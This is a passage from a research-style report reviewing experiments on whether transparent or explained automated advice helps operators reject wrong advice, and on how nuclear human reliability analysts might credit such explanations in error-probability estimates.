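Van de Merwe and colleagues describe the overall trend as promising for people who respond to an agent's proposals, the closest match to a crew receiving advice. Short notes that none of the studies in their review found a significant drop in accuracy. But Tatasciore and colleagues' 2024 paper reports that in a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, greater transparency made people more inclined to agree with the advice, less likely to reject it when it was wrong, and worse at telling correct advice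 from incorrect advice.

### The same task, several times over

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have repeatedly measured both outcomes with one task. Participants choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission, based on how quickly each would arrive, how easily others could spot it, and how much fuel it would use. Missions differ in how important each quality is and in route conditions, such as rain, that can alter a vehicle's scores.

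A decision aid called the Recommender suggests one of the vehicles. It is a script, not a learned model, and the researchers set its error rate in advance. When it is wrong, its calculation either omits a condition on the route or gets the condition's effect wrong. The more transparent display adds a bar chart of the calculation, with a symbol for each condition included. If there is rain on a vehicle's route but no rain symbol above that vehicle's bar, the participant can see that the calculation left out the rain.

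The table compares the less and more transparent displays. Gegoff and colleagues counted a mission as flawed if the Recommender used wrong information, even if it suggested the right vehicle. They also defined acceptance more strictly, requiring participants to choose the right vehicle and correctly judge whether the information behind the advice was accurate.

| Experiment | Participants | How often the advice was wrong | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
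|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues | 193 students and local residents | Flawed in 35% or 10% of missions | 88% → 94% | No significant change |
| Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), group without confidence ratings | 64 students | 25% | 85% → 91% | 72% → 73% |
| Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), first experiment | 73 students | 20% | 88% → 92% | No significant change |
| Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), second experiment | 88 students | 20% | Significant rise | No significant change |

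In all four experiments, people accepted more of the correct advice when they could see more of the calculation, but they did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice. In the 2024 experiment, overall accuracy rose from about 82 to 87 per cent, and 4.5 of the 4.75 percentage points gained came from accepting correct advice.

The 2024 paper also reports a measure called sensitivity, or d′, which describes how well people distinguish correct from wrong advice:

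d′ = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. If we treat every failure to reject as an acceptance, the less transparent display gives acceptance rates of 0.85 and 0.28 and a d′ of 1.62. The more transparent display gives 0.91 and 0.27 and a d′ of 1.95. The paper's own d′ values, averaged over individual participants, are 1.79 and 2.18.

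So people got better at distinguishing good advice from bad, but they also became more inclined to agree with the Recommender. For wrong advice, the two changes almost cancelled out. If the inclination to agree had stayed the same, the higher sensitivity (d′) would have raised the rejection rate for wrong advice from 72 to about 77 per cent. A vendor could truthfully advertise the better sensitivity even though a crew using the product might still follow bad advice as often as before.

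Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) pooled six of the group's experiments and found that more transparent displays led people to accept more correct advice, decide faster and trust the aid more. The displays also increased people's bias towards agreeing with the aid, and people did not get better at rejecting wrong advice.

Among people with the more transparent display in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, those with the less reliable Recommender rejected 76 per cent of wrong advice, while those with the more reliable one rejected 65 per cent. With the more reliable version, each person saw wrong advice in at most 12 of 120 missions, so each person's rejection rate is only a rough estimate. Plant managers would presumably want software that is right far more than 90 per cent of the time, which would give operators even less reason to check it.

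### Why people miss errors they can see

Unusually, these displays showed the Recommender's actual calculation, including its mistakes, yet people still missed many of the errors. An explanation of a neural network may leave out the step that went wrong.

*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) reports that with greater transparency, people checked the automation less and decided faster. This saves time when the advice is right. In the same experiment, people checked more on high-risk missions and rejected more of the wrong advice. That would be encouraging for nuclear plants, where the stakes are obvious, but the effect of risk may not be reliable. Tatasciore and colleagues also cut participants' bonuses more for mistakes on high-risk missions in their first 2025 experiment, but found no difference in accuracy.

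Researchers have tried several ways to get people to use the extra information:

- Letting people ask for it. In the 2025 experiments, participants chose the fuller display on only 39 and 43 per cent of missions, and 33 of the 161 never chose it. In the first experiment, they tended to choose it for missions they thought were harder. Having the choice did not make them any better at rejecting wrong advice than they were with a fixed display.
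- Reminding people to check. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants whose trust was inappropriate received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not make them more accurate.
- Removing the recommendation. *Deciphering automation transparency* separated the extra information from the advice, in case a recommendation was discouraging people from thinking for themselves. The information helped only when a recommendation came with it.

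Time pressure makes automated advice harder to check. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. They were less accurate with 12 seconds. Transparency improved accuracy overall but did not offset the harm from the shorter time. Control-room crews often have more time to decide, but they also have to monitor a whole plant.

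It is still unclear at which step the checking fails. Gegoff and colleagues point out that people may not look at the calculation, or may look at it and not understand it. Eye tracking could help distinguish these two cases. If people don't look, a simpler chart will do little good.

### When the software rates its own confidence

A confidence rating is a much shorter explanation than a chart and could direct operators' attention to the advice that most needs checking. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, another 67 students saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned in training that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent confidence.

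The labels changed people's behaviour without making them more accurate overall. People rejected the Recommender's wrong advice 74 per cent of the time when it was "somewhat" confident, but only 64 per cent of the time when it was "highly" confident. Relying more on advice that is usually right is reasonable, but it makes the rare confident mistake harder to catch. The more transparent display did not reduce this effect.

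Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested two kinds of explanation with students steering a simulated ship to avoid a collision. The advice came from a formula that scored each turn for safety, efficiency and compliance with the rules of navigation, and the researchers added errors to it.

In the first experiment, 72 students learned in advance that the formula took the rules into account. The aid was wrong in 4 of the 32 cases that needed a turn. Students followed 68 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 85 per cent in an earlier experiment without this explanation. This is one of the largest improvements in rejecting wrong advice, but it is weak evidence that the explanation helped, because there was no control group and the formula itself had changed. The earlier version ignored the rules. Pharmer and colleagues are also inconsistent about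 whether the students steered more safely. Their abstract reports better performance than in the earlier experiment, but their general discussion reports no difference in safety.

The second experiment did have a control group, as only some of its 56 students saw a confidence rating with each suggestion. The aid was wrong in 8 of the 32 cases that needed a turn. Students who saw the ratings followed 61 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 51 per cent for those who did not. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), but there was no sign that the ratings helped.

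The ratings themselves may be partly to blame:

| Difficulty of the case | Confidence shown | How often the advice was right |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 75–80% | 9 of 9 |
| Medium | 70–74% | 8 of 11 |
| High | 65–69% | 7 of 12 |

The advice was right in every easy case but in little more than half of the hard ones. The ratings that students saw fell only from 77 to 67 per cent, so they would have had little reason to suspect that the risk of an error had risen from zero to about two in five.

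An older experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had a better result. Pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft, and those who saw how confidence in the advice changed from case to case were less likely to follow wrong advice. But Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) point out that the low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it, and some reported doing so. Confidence ratings therefore seem most useful when a low rating is a strong sign of error, and a well-designed system might not offer such bad advice at all.

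### Showing the plant instead of the reasoning

The altitude display in Trapsilawati's air traffic experiments let controllers see for themselves that a recommended manoeuvre was dangerous. The Australian displays mostly added the Recommender's own calculation, which participants had to compare with the map to find a mistake. This may explain why only the air traffic display clearly helped people reject bad advice, although the tasks and participants also differed.

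Short's two experiments come close to testing the value of such independent evidence. Participants used snowfall forecasts to decide whether to close a school, which was the correct choice if more than 6 inches fell. The forecasts were right 70 or 90 per cent of the time, and some came with the raw data. In the first experiment, with 208 people, errors arose because weather is hard to predict, and the raw data matched even the wrong forecasts. In the second, with 163 people, errors arose because the forecasting algorithm had miscalculated, so the raw data could reveal them.

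More reliable forecasts increased trust, dependence and accuracy. Short found only trends for the raw data, which seemed to help most when the forecasts were less reliable. These measures alone do not show whether people rejected more of the wrong forecasts. The distinction between faulty data and faulty diagnosis is still useful for a control room. If software diagnoses a leak because a flow meter is stuck, displaying the meter's reading only repeats the error. If the meter is working and the software's diagnosis is wrong, the reading could expose the mistake.

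### Trained pilots and nuclear operators

Most of these participants were students, who may use an explanation differently from people who know the job. Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) note that experiments with experts in realistic tasks, including Halden's, have generally favoured transparency. At Halden, though, displays that tracked procedure automation brought no clear benefit.

A newer experiment with professionals found that transparency did harm. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 US Army aviators on a computer simulation in which they managed four tasks at once. Automation could take over some of the work when a model estimated that the aviator's workload called for it. The displays were either opaque or transparent, with the transparent ones showing the automation's state and its reasons. The handover was either voluntary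 or forced.

The transparent displays increased workload (p = 0.002) and made the aviators worse at monitoring the systems. With the opaque displays, aviators understood the situation better and were better at predicting what would happen next (p = 0.005). Transparency did not significantly increase trust. The experiment varied the display and the handover but not the correctness of the automation, so it gives no rate for rejecting wrong advice. It suggests that experience won't necessarily keep operators from doing worse when they have more to read.

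Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, with transparency at selected moments or on request. This might well reduce workload, but in the 2025 vehicle experiments, the students who could request more detail caught no more wrong advice. A plant using this arrangement to help operators catch errors would therefore need to test whether it does.

None of the experiments described here tested nuclear operators with explained advice from a learned model. In a 2022 meta-analysis of research in other fields, Schemmer and colleagues found that people given explained AI advice performed better than people with no AI help. They found no effect when they compared explained advice with the same kind of advice without an explanation. Short cites the meta-analysis as evidence that explanations of AI decisions improve people's performance, but the first comparison does not separate the effect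 of the explanation from that of the advice. A nuclear trial would therefore need at least one group of crews with the advice alone and another with the advice and its explanation. It would also need enough wrong advice to compare how often each group rejects it.

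## Whether explanations can lower a human error estimate

Until someone runs such a trial, an analyst who wants to lower an HEP because a control room explains its automated advice has to build the case from separate premises:

1. Operators make more errors when they cannot see into the software that advises them.
2. An explanation lets them see into it.
3. It still does so in the accident scenario that the analyst is modelling.
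4. The analyst knows how much the error probability falls as a result.

If one of these is false, the explanation may still be worth having, but the analyst has no number to claim for it.

### Does opacity cause errors?

The IDHEAS weight of 2 for opacity depends heavily on one air traffic control experiment. A sceptic could object that the controllers in that experiment lacked information about the aircraft, and that nobody has shown that an opaque neural network leads a reactor crew into error.

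The best reply is that evidence good enough for the NRC to add a penalty should also be good enough to remove it once the cause has gone. This is persuasive, but it only justifies returning the weight to 1. Regulators also have a reason to treat undeserved penalties and undeserved credits differently. An undeserved penalty makes a plant look riskier than it is and may send money to the wrong problem, while an undeserved credit hides a risk.

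Whether explanations lower the estimate also depends on the baseline. Suppose crews have a 0.01 probability of misunderstanding the hidden leak from the earlier example. The plant installs an opaque diagnosis program, and the analyst applies the weight of 2, which raises the estimate to 0.02. Adding explanations brings it back to 0.01. That is half the estimate for the opaque program, but no lower than the estimate before the plant installed the software. Any improvement over the old control room would have to come from the program's advice.

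Many analysts would never apply the penalty for opacity, because the NRC's worksheet includes a ready-made sentence based on the assumption that trained operators find control-room systems transparent. A plant can claim credit for removing opacity only if it first admits that its software is opaque to its operators.

### Does an explanation make the software predictable?

The opacity attribute in IDHEAS-ECA concerns whether personnel can predict what a system will do, whereas most explanations describe what it has just done. An operator may read that the make-up flow contributed most to a leak diagnosis and still be unable to predict what diagnosis the program would give if the drain sensor stuck.

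Researchers could test this by showing crews new sets of readings and asking them to predict the software's diagnosis. Suppose explanations raise the share of correct predictions from 60 to 90 per cent when the software is right, but leave it at 20 per cent when the software is wrong. The crews would have learned to expect correct diagnoses without learning which conditions cause the software to make errors.

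A defender of explanations could reply that operators don't need to predict every output, only to know when to stop relying on the software. This is close to what Skraaning and colleagues call attainable comprehension. For a diagnosis program, it might be enough to know that its training data never included two simultaneous leaks. This standard is reasonable and easier to test. But a plant could convey such a limit in operator training or with a warning on the display, without explaining individual diagnoses, and the credit for a lower error estimate would then belong to the training or the warning.

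### Does the benefit survive an accident?

A failed sensor can corrupt both the advice and its explanation. The plant may also enter a state the training data did not cover, making the software wrong more often just when the crew has less time to check its advice.

Effects on crews can reverse from one kind of plant to another. Blackett and colleagues describe a staffing experiment from 2000 in which crews of four did better than crews of three in a conventional plant, but crews of two did better than crews of four in a simulated advanced plant. The experiment was not about explanations, but it is a reason not to assume that something that helps crews in one kind of plant will do no harm in another.

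Researchers could test explanations in simulated accidents, though the results might not fully carry over to new plants. Blackett and colleagues expect findings about computerised procedures to carry over more easily than findings about workload. Findings about explained advice probably fall between the two. Reading and judging a diagnosis is much the same task in any control room, but whether anyone has time to do it depends on how many reactors the crew is watching. An analyst might therefore reuse existing evidence about how operators interpret an explanation, but would need new evidence about whether they read it during an accident.

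### Why one weight cannot carry the effect

Nobody has measured how much an explanation changes a reactor crew's error probability. An analyst can sometimes avoid needing that number by running a sensitivity analysis. If the plant's risk is acceptable even with the full penalty for opaque automation, the size of the benefit doesn't matter. If the risk is acceptable only without the penalty, the decision depends on the credit given for explanations, and the analyst needs strong evidence to justify it.

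A more basic problem is that explanations may have no single effect size to measure. In a hypothetical example, software gives the right advice 95 per cent of the time.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice that operators reject | 5% | 2% |
| Wrong advice that operators accept | 40% | 70% |
| Overall error | 6.75% | 5.4% |

The overall figures come from weighting each kind of error by how often it can occur:

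without explanations: 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.0675

with explanations: 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.054

The weight for explanations is 0.4 when the advice is right and 1.75 when it is wrong. An analyst who saw only the overall figures would use 5.4 ÷ 6.75, or 0.8, for both cases, which is too high for the first and too low for the second.

Whether explanations lower the error estimate also depends on how reliable the software is. In this example, explanations reduce overall error only if more than 91 per cent of the advice is right. If an unfamiliar accident lowered that share to 80 per cent, overall error would be 15.6 per cent with explanations, compared with 12 per cent without them.

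The two kinds of error may also have different consequences. Operators who reject a correct diagnosis of a leak may still find the leak themselves, but those who accept a wrong diagnosis of a faulty flow meter may stop looking. If only the second mistake lets the make-up water run out, explanations would raise the probability of that accident from 2 per cent (0.05 × 0.40) to 3.5 per cent (0.05 × 0.70), a 75 per cent increase, even though they improved the crew's average accuracy.

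A jump from 40 to 70 per cent is more extreme than the experiments on advice suggest, since most of them found no significant change in how often people rejected wrong advice. But the averaged weight also misleads when acceptance of wrong advice stays the same. If operators accept 40 per cent of wrong advice with or without explanations, overall error falls from 6.75 to 3.9 per cent, which suggests a weight of about 0.58. Applying that weight to a crew that has received wrong advice would lower the crew's estimated error probability, even though explanations have not changed the actual probability.

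Analysts can avoid this by modelling two human failure events, one for right advice and one for wrong advice:

probability of failure = P(right advice) × HEP given right advice + P(wrong advice) × HEP given wrong advice

This fits the NRC's guidance that analysts should define a human failure event partly by the cues that prompt the action. A crew has different cues when its software reports a faulty meter than when it reports a leak. Analysts have to use the probability of wrong advice in the accident being analyzed, which could be much higher than the software's average error rate.

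### Three claims an analyst might make

The most modest claim is that an explanation removes the need to raise the error estimate for opacity. IDHEAS-ECA lets the analyst leave out the opacity attribute, although the NRC asks for a rationale when the reason for doing so isn't obvious. It isn't obvious for a neural network, so the analyst would need to support the rationale with something like the prediction test described above.

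A bolder claim is that a good explanation deserves a weight below 1. IDHEAS-ECA has no such weights, and its additive formula would not work with them anyway. Two helpful features with weights of 0.4 and 0.5 would give:

1 + (0.4 − 1) + (0.5 − 1) = −0.1

The error probability would be negative. The same formula would also give a bonus almost no effect when conditions are bad. If a penalty of 10 already applied, a weight of 0.5 would reduce the total multiplier only from 10 to 9.5, whereas multiplying the weights would reduce it to 5. The NRC would have to change the formula as well as the tables to give bonuses.

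Analysts can instead argue, as they might for a better display, that the software makes the task less complex. A program might do this by narrowing four possible causes of a rising make-up flow to one. However, the narrowing comes from the program's advice rather than its explanation, and wrong advice narrows the search to the wrong cause.

An analyst might also claim a separate recovery credit because an explanation could help the crew catch wrong advice after accepting it. IDHEAS-ECA permits this through the recovery factor R, but the NRC warns that recovery is less likely when it relies on the same context as the original error. An explanation usually comes from the same software and sensors as the advice and appears at the same moment. If the crew read the explanation and still accepted the wrong diagnosis, the explanation has already failed as a safeguard. The case for recovery credit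 would be stronger if the software kept checking its diagnosis and, ten minutes later, flagged a reading that no longer fitted.

The rules for this credit are unfinished. Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, lists three attributes that raise the error estimate when nobody checks the work, but says analysts cannot always tell whether a given opportunity for recovery is already included in the estimate. The NRC plans further guidance but has not set standard values for R, mainly because the chance of recovery varies so much between situations.

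R has a minimum of 1, so it cannot represent an explanation that makes recovery less likely. In the invented example, the value for wrong advice would be 0.40 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.57. An analyst who found such an effect would have to account for it elsewhere, for instance by raising the HEP for wrong advice in a sensitivity analysis.

### How many trials a measured benefit would need

A plant that wanted to measure the benefit could run crews with and without explanations and compare their error rates. The number of independent trials needed in each condition is roughly:

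n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test that limits the chance of finding a difference where there is none to 5 per cent. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, the chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size.

| Fall in error rate | Trials needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 1% to 0.5% | about 4,700 |
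| 10% to 5% | about 430 |
| 40% to 20% | about 80 |

The 2009 Halden study had 72 runs. Demonstrating a fall in the human error probability from 1 to 0.5 per cent would take about 130 studies of that size, and demonstrating a fall from 10 to 5 per cent would take 12.

Even these numbers are too low, because they are calculated as if the trials were independent. A crew that misreads one explanation is more likely to misread the next. If each crew does eight runs and the correlation between its results is 0.1, researchers need 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7 times as many trials, or about 730 instead of 430.

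To measure how well crews catch wrong advice, researchers can count only the trials in which the advice is wrong. If the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time, 430 such trials would require 8,600 runs in each condition. Researchers could make the software wrong more often, but people who see more errors may become more suspicious, as they seemed to in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment. The most realistic test is the first wrong suggestion after a long series of good ones, and each crew can take that test only once.

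Serious harm is much easier to detect than a modest benefit. Detecting a rise from 40 to 70 per cent in the acceptance of wrong advice would take only about 40 trials per condition. If each crew is surprised only once, that still means 80 crews in total, far more than took part in the 2009 study. But a regulator could reasonably ask for this test first, because a plant that cannot rule out such harm should not claim a benefit.

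### Getting more from fewer trials

Using harder scenarios is the simplest way to reduce the number of trials needed, as the table above shows, but the results may not apply to easier scenarios. Suppose crews fail 10 per cent of the time in a hard scenario, with 9 points from wrong diagnoses and 1 point from slips at the controls. If explanations prevent 5 of the 9 points from wrong diagnoses, they halve the error rate. In an easier scenario where crews make only the slips, the same explanations would have no effect. Researchers can partly guard against this problem by testing at two levels of difficulty. If explanations halve error rates of both 40 and 10 per cent, it is more plausible, though not certain, that they would also halve a rate of 1 per cent.

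Researchers can also measure a behaviour that is more common than failure, such as whether operators look at a second instrument before accepting a diagnosis. About 40 instances of wrong advice per condition would be enough to detect a rise in such checks from 30 to 60 per cent. The analyst would also need to know how often crews that check then reject the advice. Trust ratings would be a poor substitute for counting checks, because the operators at Halden trusted the procedure automation more, and checked the system less, when they had its displays.

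Response time is another useful measure, since every run produces one. Chang summarises two analyses of operators' response times, one of older US experiments and one that added data from HAMMLAB. The times generally fit a lognormal distribution, and short control-room actions varied the most. In the older data, the 95th percentile could be up to six times the median, while a factor of two seemed a reasonable limit for long actions.

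The credit for a faster response depends heavily on this spread. Suppose a crew has exactly 30 minutes to respond and needs a median of 10, and an explanation cuts that median by 2 minutes.

| 95th percentile of the time required | Pt without the explanation | Pt with the explanation | Runs per condition to detect the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the median | 0.46% | 0.09% | about 56 |
| Six times the median | 16% | 11% | about 370 |

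A ten-minute action is short, so the second row may be more realistic. IDHEAS-ECA defines the time required as the time a crew needs if it makes no cognitive errors, but Chang notes that the recorded times include those of crews that started with the wrong procedure and then corrected themselves. If an explanation saves time by preventing such mistakes, the analyst should not use it to lower both Pt and the cognitive part of the HEP, because that would count the same benefit twice.

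Bayesian updating lets an analyst start with an estimate based on weaker evidence and revise it as crew trials come in. Suppose experiments with students suggest that people accept 35 per cent of wrong advice when it comes with explanations, and the analyst treats this evidence as equivalent to 20 crew trials. Licensed crews then accept 8 of 40 wrong suggestions. The new estimate is (7 + 8) ÷ (20 + 40), or 25 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of about 16 to 35 per cent. If the analyst had treated the student evidence as equivalent to 200 trials, the estimate would have been 32.5 per cent. The reliability of the estimate therefore depends on the analyst's judgment of how closely students resemble operators.

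The starting assumptions can also rule out an answer. Radziszewski and Sakurahara started with weights between 1 and 5, so no amount of data could produce a weight below 1, even if explanations halved errors. Their sensitivity analysis may be more helpful for planning experiments. It ranks the inputs by how much each contributes to the uncertainty in the HEP, and in one case the largest contributor was a weight with no data behind it. If the opacity weight ranked near the bottom for a particular action, a plant would have little reason to pay for hundreds of trials.

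### Pooling simulator data for new designs

No single laboratory is likely to run thousands of trials, but plants already train their operators in simulators, and the NRC's SACADA database collects results from this training. In one scenario that Chang describes, a cooling-water pump stopped, and one of the 14 crews failed to recognise this. The database records that no procedure directed the crew to the signal and that the alarm panels had been dark until then, so an analyst can tell what kind of error it was.

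One failure in 14 is about 7 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 34 per cent. If 31 plants each contributed 14 crews, they would produce 434 runs, about enough for one of the two groups needed to compare failure rates of 10 and 5 per cent. For these runs to be evidence about explanations, the training would have to include wrong advice, and instructors would have to record what the explanation displayed. Chang also reports that early comparisons found differences between simulator data and other sources, such as maintenance records, that were too large to neglect. Pooling the data without finding the cause of those differences could produce a precise but wrong estimate.

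The NRC also has a cheaper source of data. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues describe a programme that uses novices, former operators and other people with nuclear expertise. A member of the research team plays the senior operator to limit how much crews vary in solving the same problem. In the programme's two automation experiments, the software either waited for the operator's consent or went ahead unless the operator objected. Going ahead unless the operator objected sometimes produced faster responses, but it increased workload in some scenarios. Trust did not differ significantly overall. People's general attitude to automation before the experiment predicted how they used it, so a trial of explanations should measure that attitude or test the same people with and without explanations.

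HRA methods already draw general error rates from simulator studies. For a new design, Blackett and colleagues want analysts to use such studies as direct inputs too. Watching crews can reveal failures that nobody had listed, such as two operators debating a bar chart while a tank empties. Finding such a failure takes far fewer runs than measuring its probability. A failure that happens in one run in ten has a 90 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 22 independent runs.

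Blackett and colleagues go further and argue that such studies can sufficiently indicate the human contribution to risk until a plant has operating experience. That is reasonable for deciding which failures to model and which conditions make them worse. It is harder to accept as a basis for lowering a human error probability by a specific amount, because that would require many trials.

### Where regulators and researchers stand

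Morrow and Hughes Green, human factors psychologists at the NRC, wrote in July 2026 that operators perform best when displays clearly show what automated systems are going to do. They also warned that trusting automation too much or too little can cause errors. They want applicants to show in realistic simulator scenarios that operators can do their jobs, but do not propose a numerical credit for transparency or explanations.

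The NRC finalised Part 53, its new licensing rule for advanced reactors, in 2026. The rule distinguishes plants that will need operators to help control an accident from plants that will be able to rely entirely on their own systems. At the latter, an explanation could make little difference to the estimated risk of the accidents that the plant handles by itself. Any credit for explanations would therefore matter mainly at plants that depend on their crews.

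The NRC's detailed guidance is still developing. In January 2026 it published a fourth revision of its control-room guidelines, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026), but the section on automation systems is not listed among those updated. *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, examines designers' plans and leaves the adequacy of existing guidance to possible later reports. The NRC published its own assessment of autonomous operation in May 2026. A further report, on dividing work between people and machines, had no publication date as of August.

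Ongoing international work also includes the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's mock application for artificial intelligence in plant monitoring. The programme for the *Me, Myself, and AI* session at the NRC's 2026 conference listed a talk by Andreas Bye of the Halden project on how keeping a human in the loop can speed up AI deployment. A plant that makes this argument relies on its operators to catch the software's mistakes, so it needs to know how often they do.

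In a report for the Swedish regulator SSM on HRA for small modular reactors, Claire Blackett and two colleagues at the consultancy Risk Pilot expect early analyses to be highly uncertain, because people have so little experience of running such plants. Their conclusions are not necessarily SSM's. They leave the question of how much uncertainty is tolerable for future research. They accept that safer reactor designs can offset some of the uncertainty, but still want a thorough analysis of what people might do wrong. In the foreword, SSM says that the shortage of data on highly automated systems makes it hard to judge whether a design is safe enough.

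The report also calls for analysts to pay more attention to latent errors, which go unnoticed until something exposes them. For example, an engineer might label several past leaks as faulty meters in the training data for advisory software. The software would learn the mistake, and a faithful explanation would repeat it. Analysts should include such errors in the probability of wrong advice, which an explanation for the crew does not lower.

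Khalid, Bui and colleagues (2026) make a more formal proposal in *Socio‐Technical Risk‐Informed AI‐Driven Automation Trustworthiness Evaluation (ST‐RATE)*. They define trustworthiness as the degree of confidence that a system will work as expected in all the conditions where people will use it. They say an evaluation has to set performance requirements based on risk, cover the interactions between people, software and the physical plant, and calculate how uncertain the result is.

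Khalid and colleagues contrast a definition based on performance with methods that judge a system by attributes such as reliability and transparency, which they consider too subjective for nuclear regulation. Their criticism applies to lowering a human error estimate because a system explains its advice. A system could score well for transparency because it has a clear explanation screen, even if operators accept its wrong advice as often as they would without it. A definition based on performance would require evidence about what the operators do.

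The invented crew trials can illustrate a statement that fits such a definition. Suppose that, under the plant's risk model, crews must accept no more than 30 per cent of wrong advice. Given the 25 per cent estimate from the Bayesian example, the analyst could be about 82 per cent confident that crews meet this requirement. A regulator could then decide whether that is enough or ask for more trials.

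Khalid and colleagues say ST-RATE can produce numbers from limited data without relying too heavily on expert opinion. They demonstrate it in a companion paper on an automated fire watch, a job plants normally give to a person. Advice on a diagnosis would be a harder case because the result depends on whether the crew believes the software. Modeling the crew's response would require the same data on right and wrong advice that HRA analysts lack.
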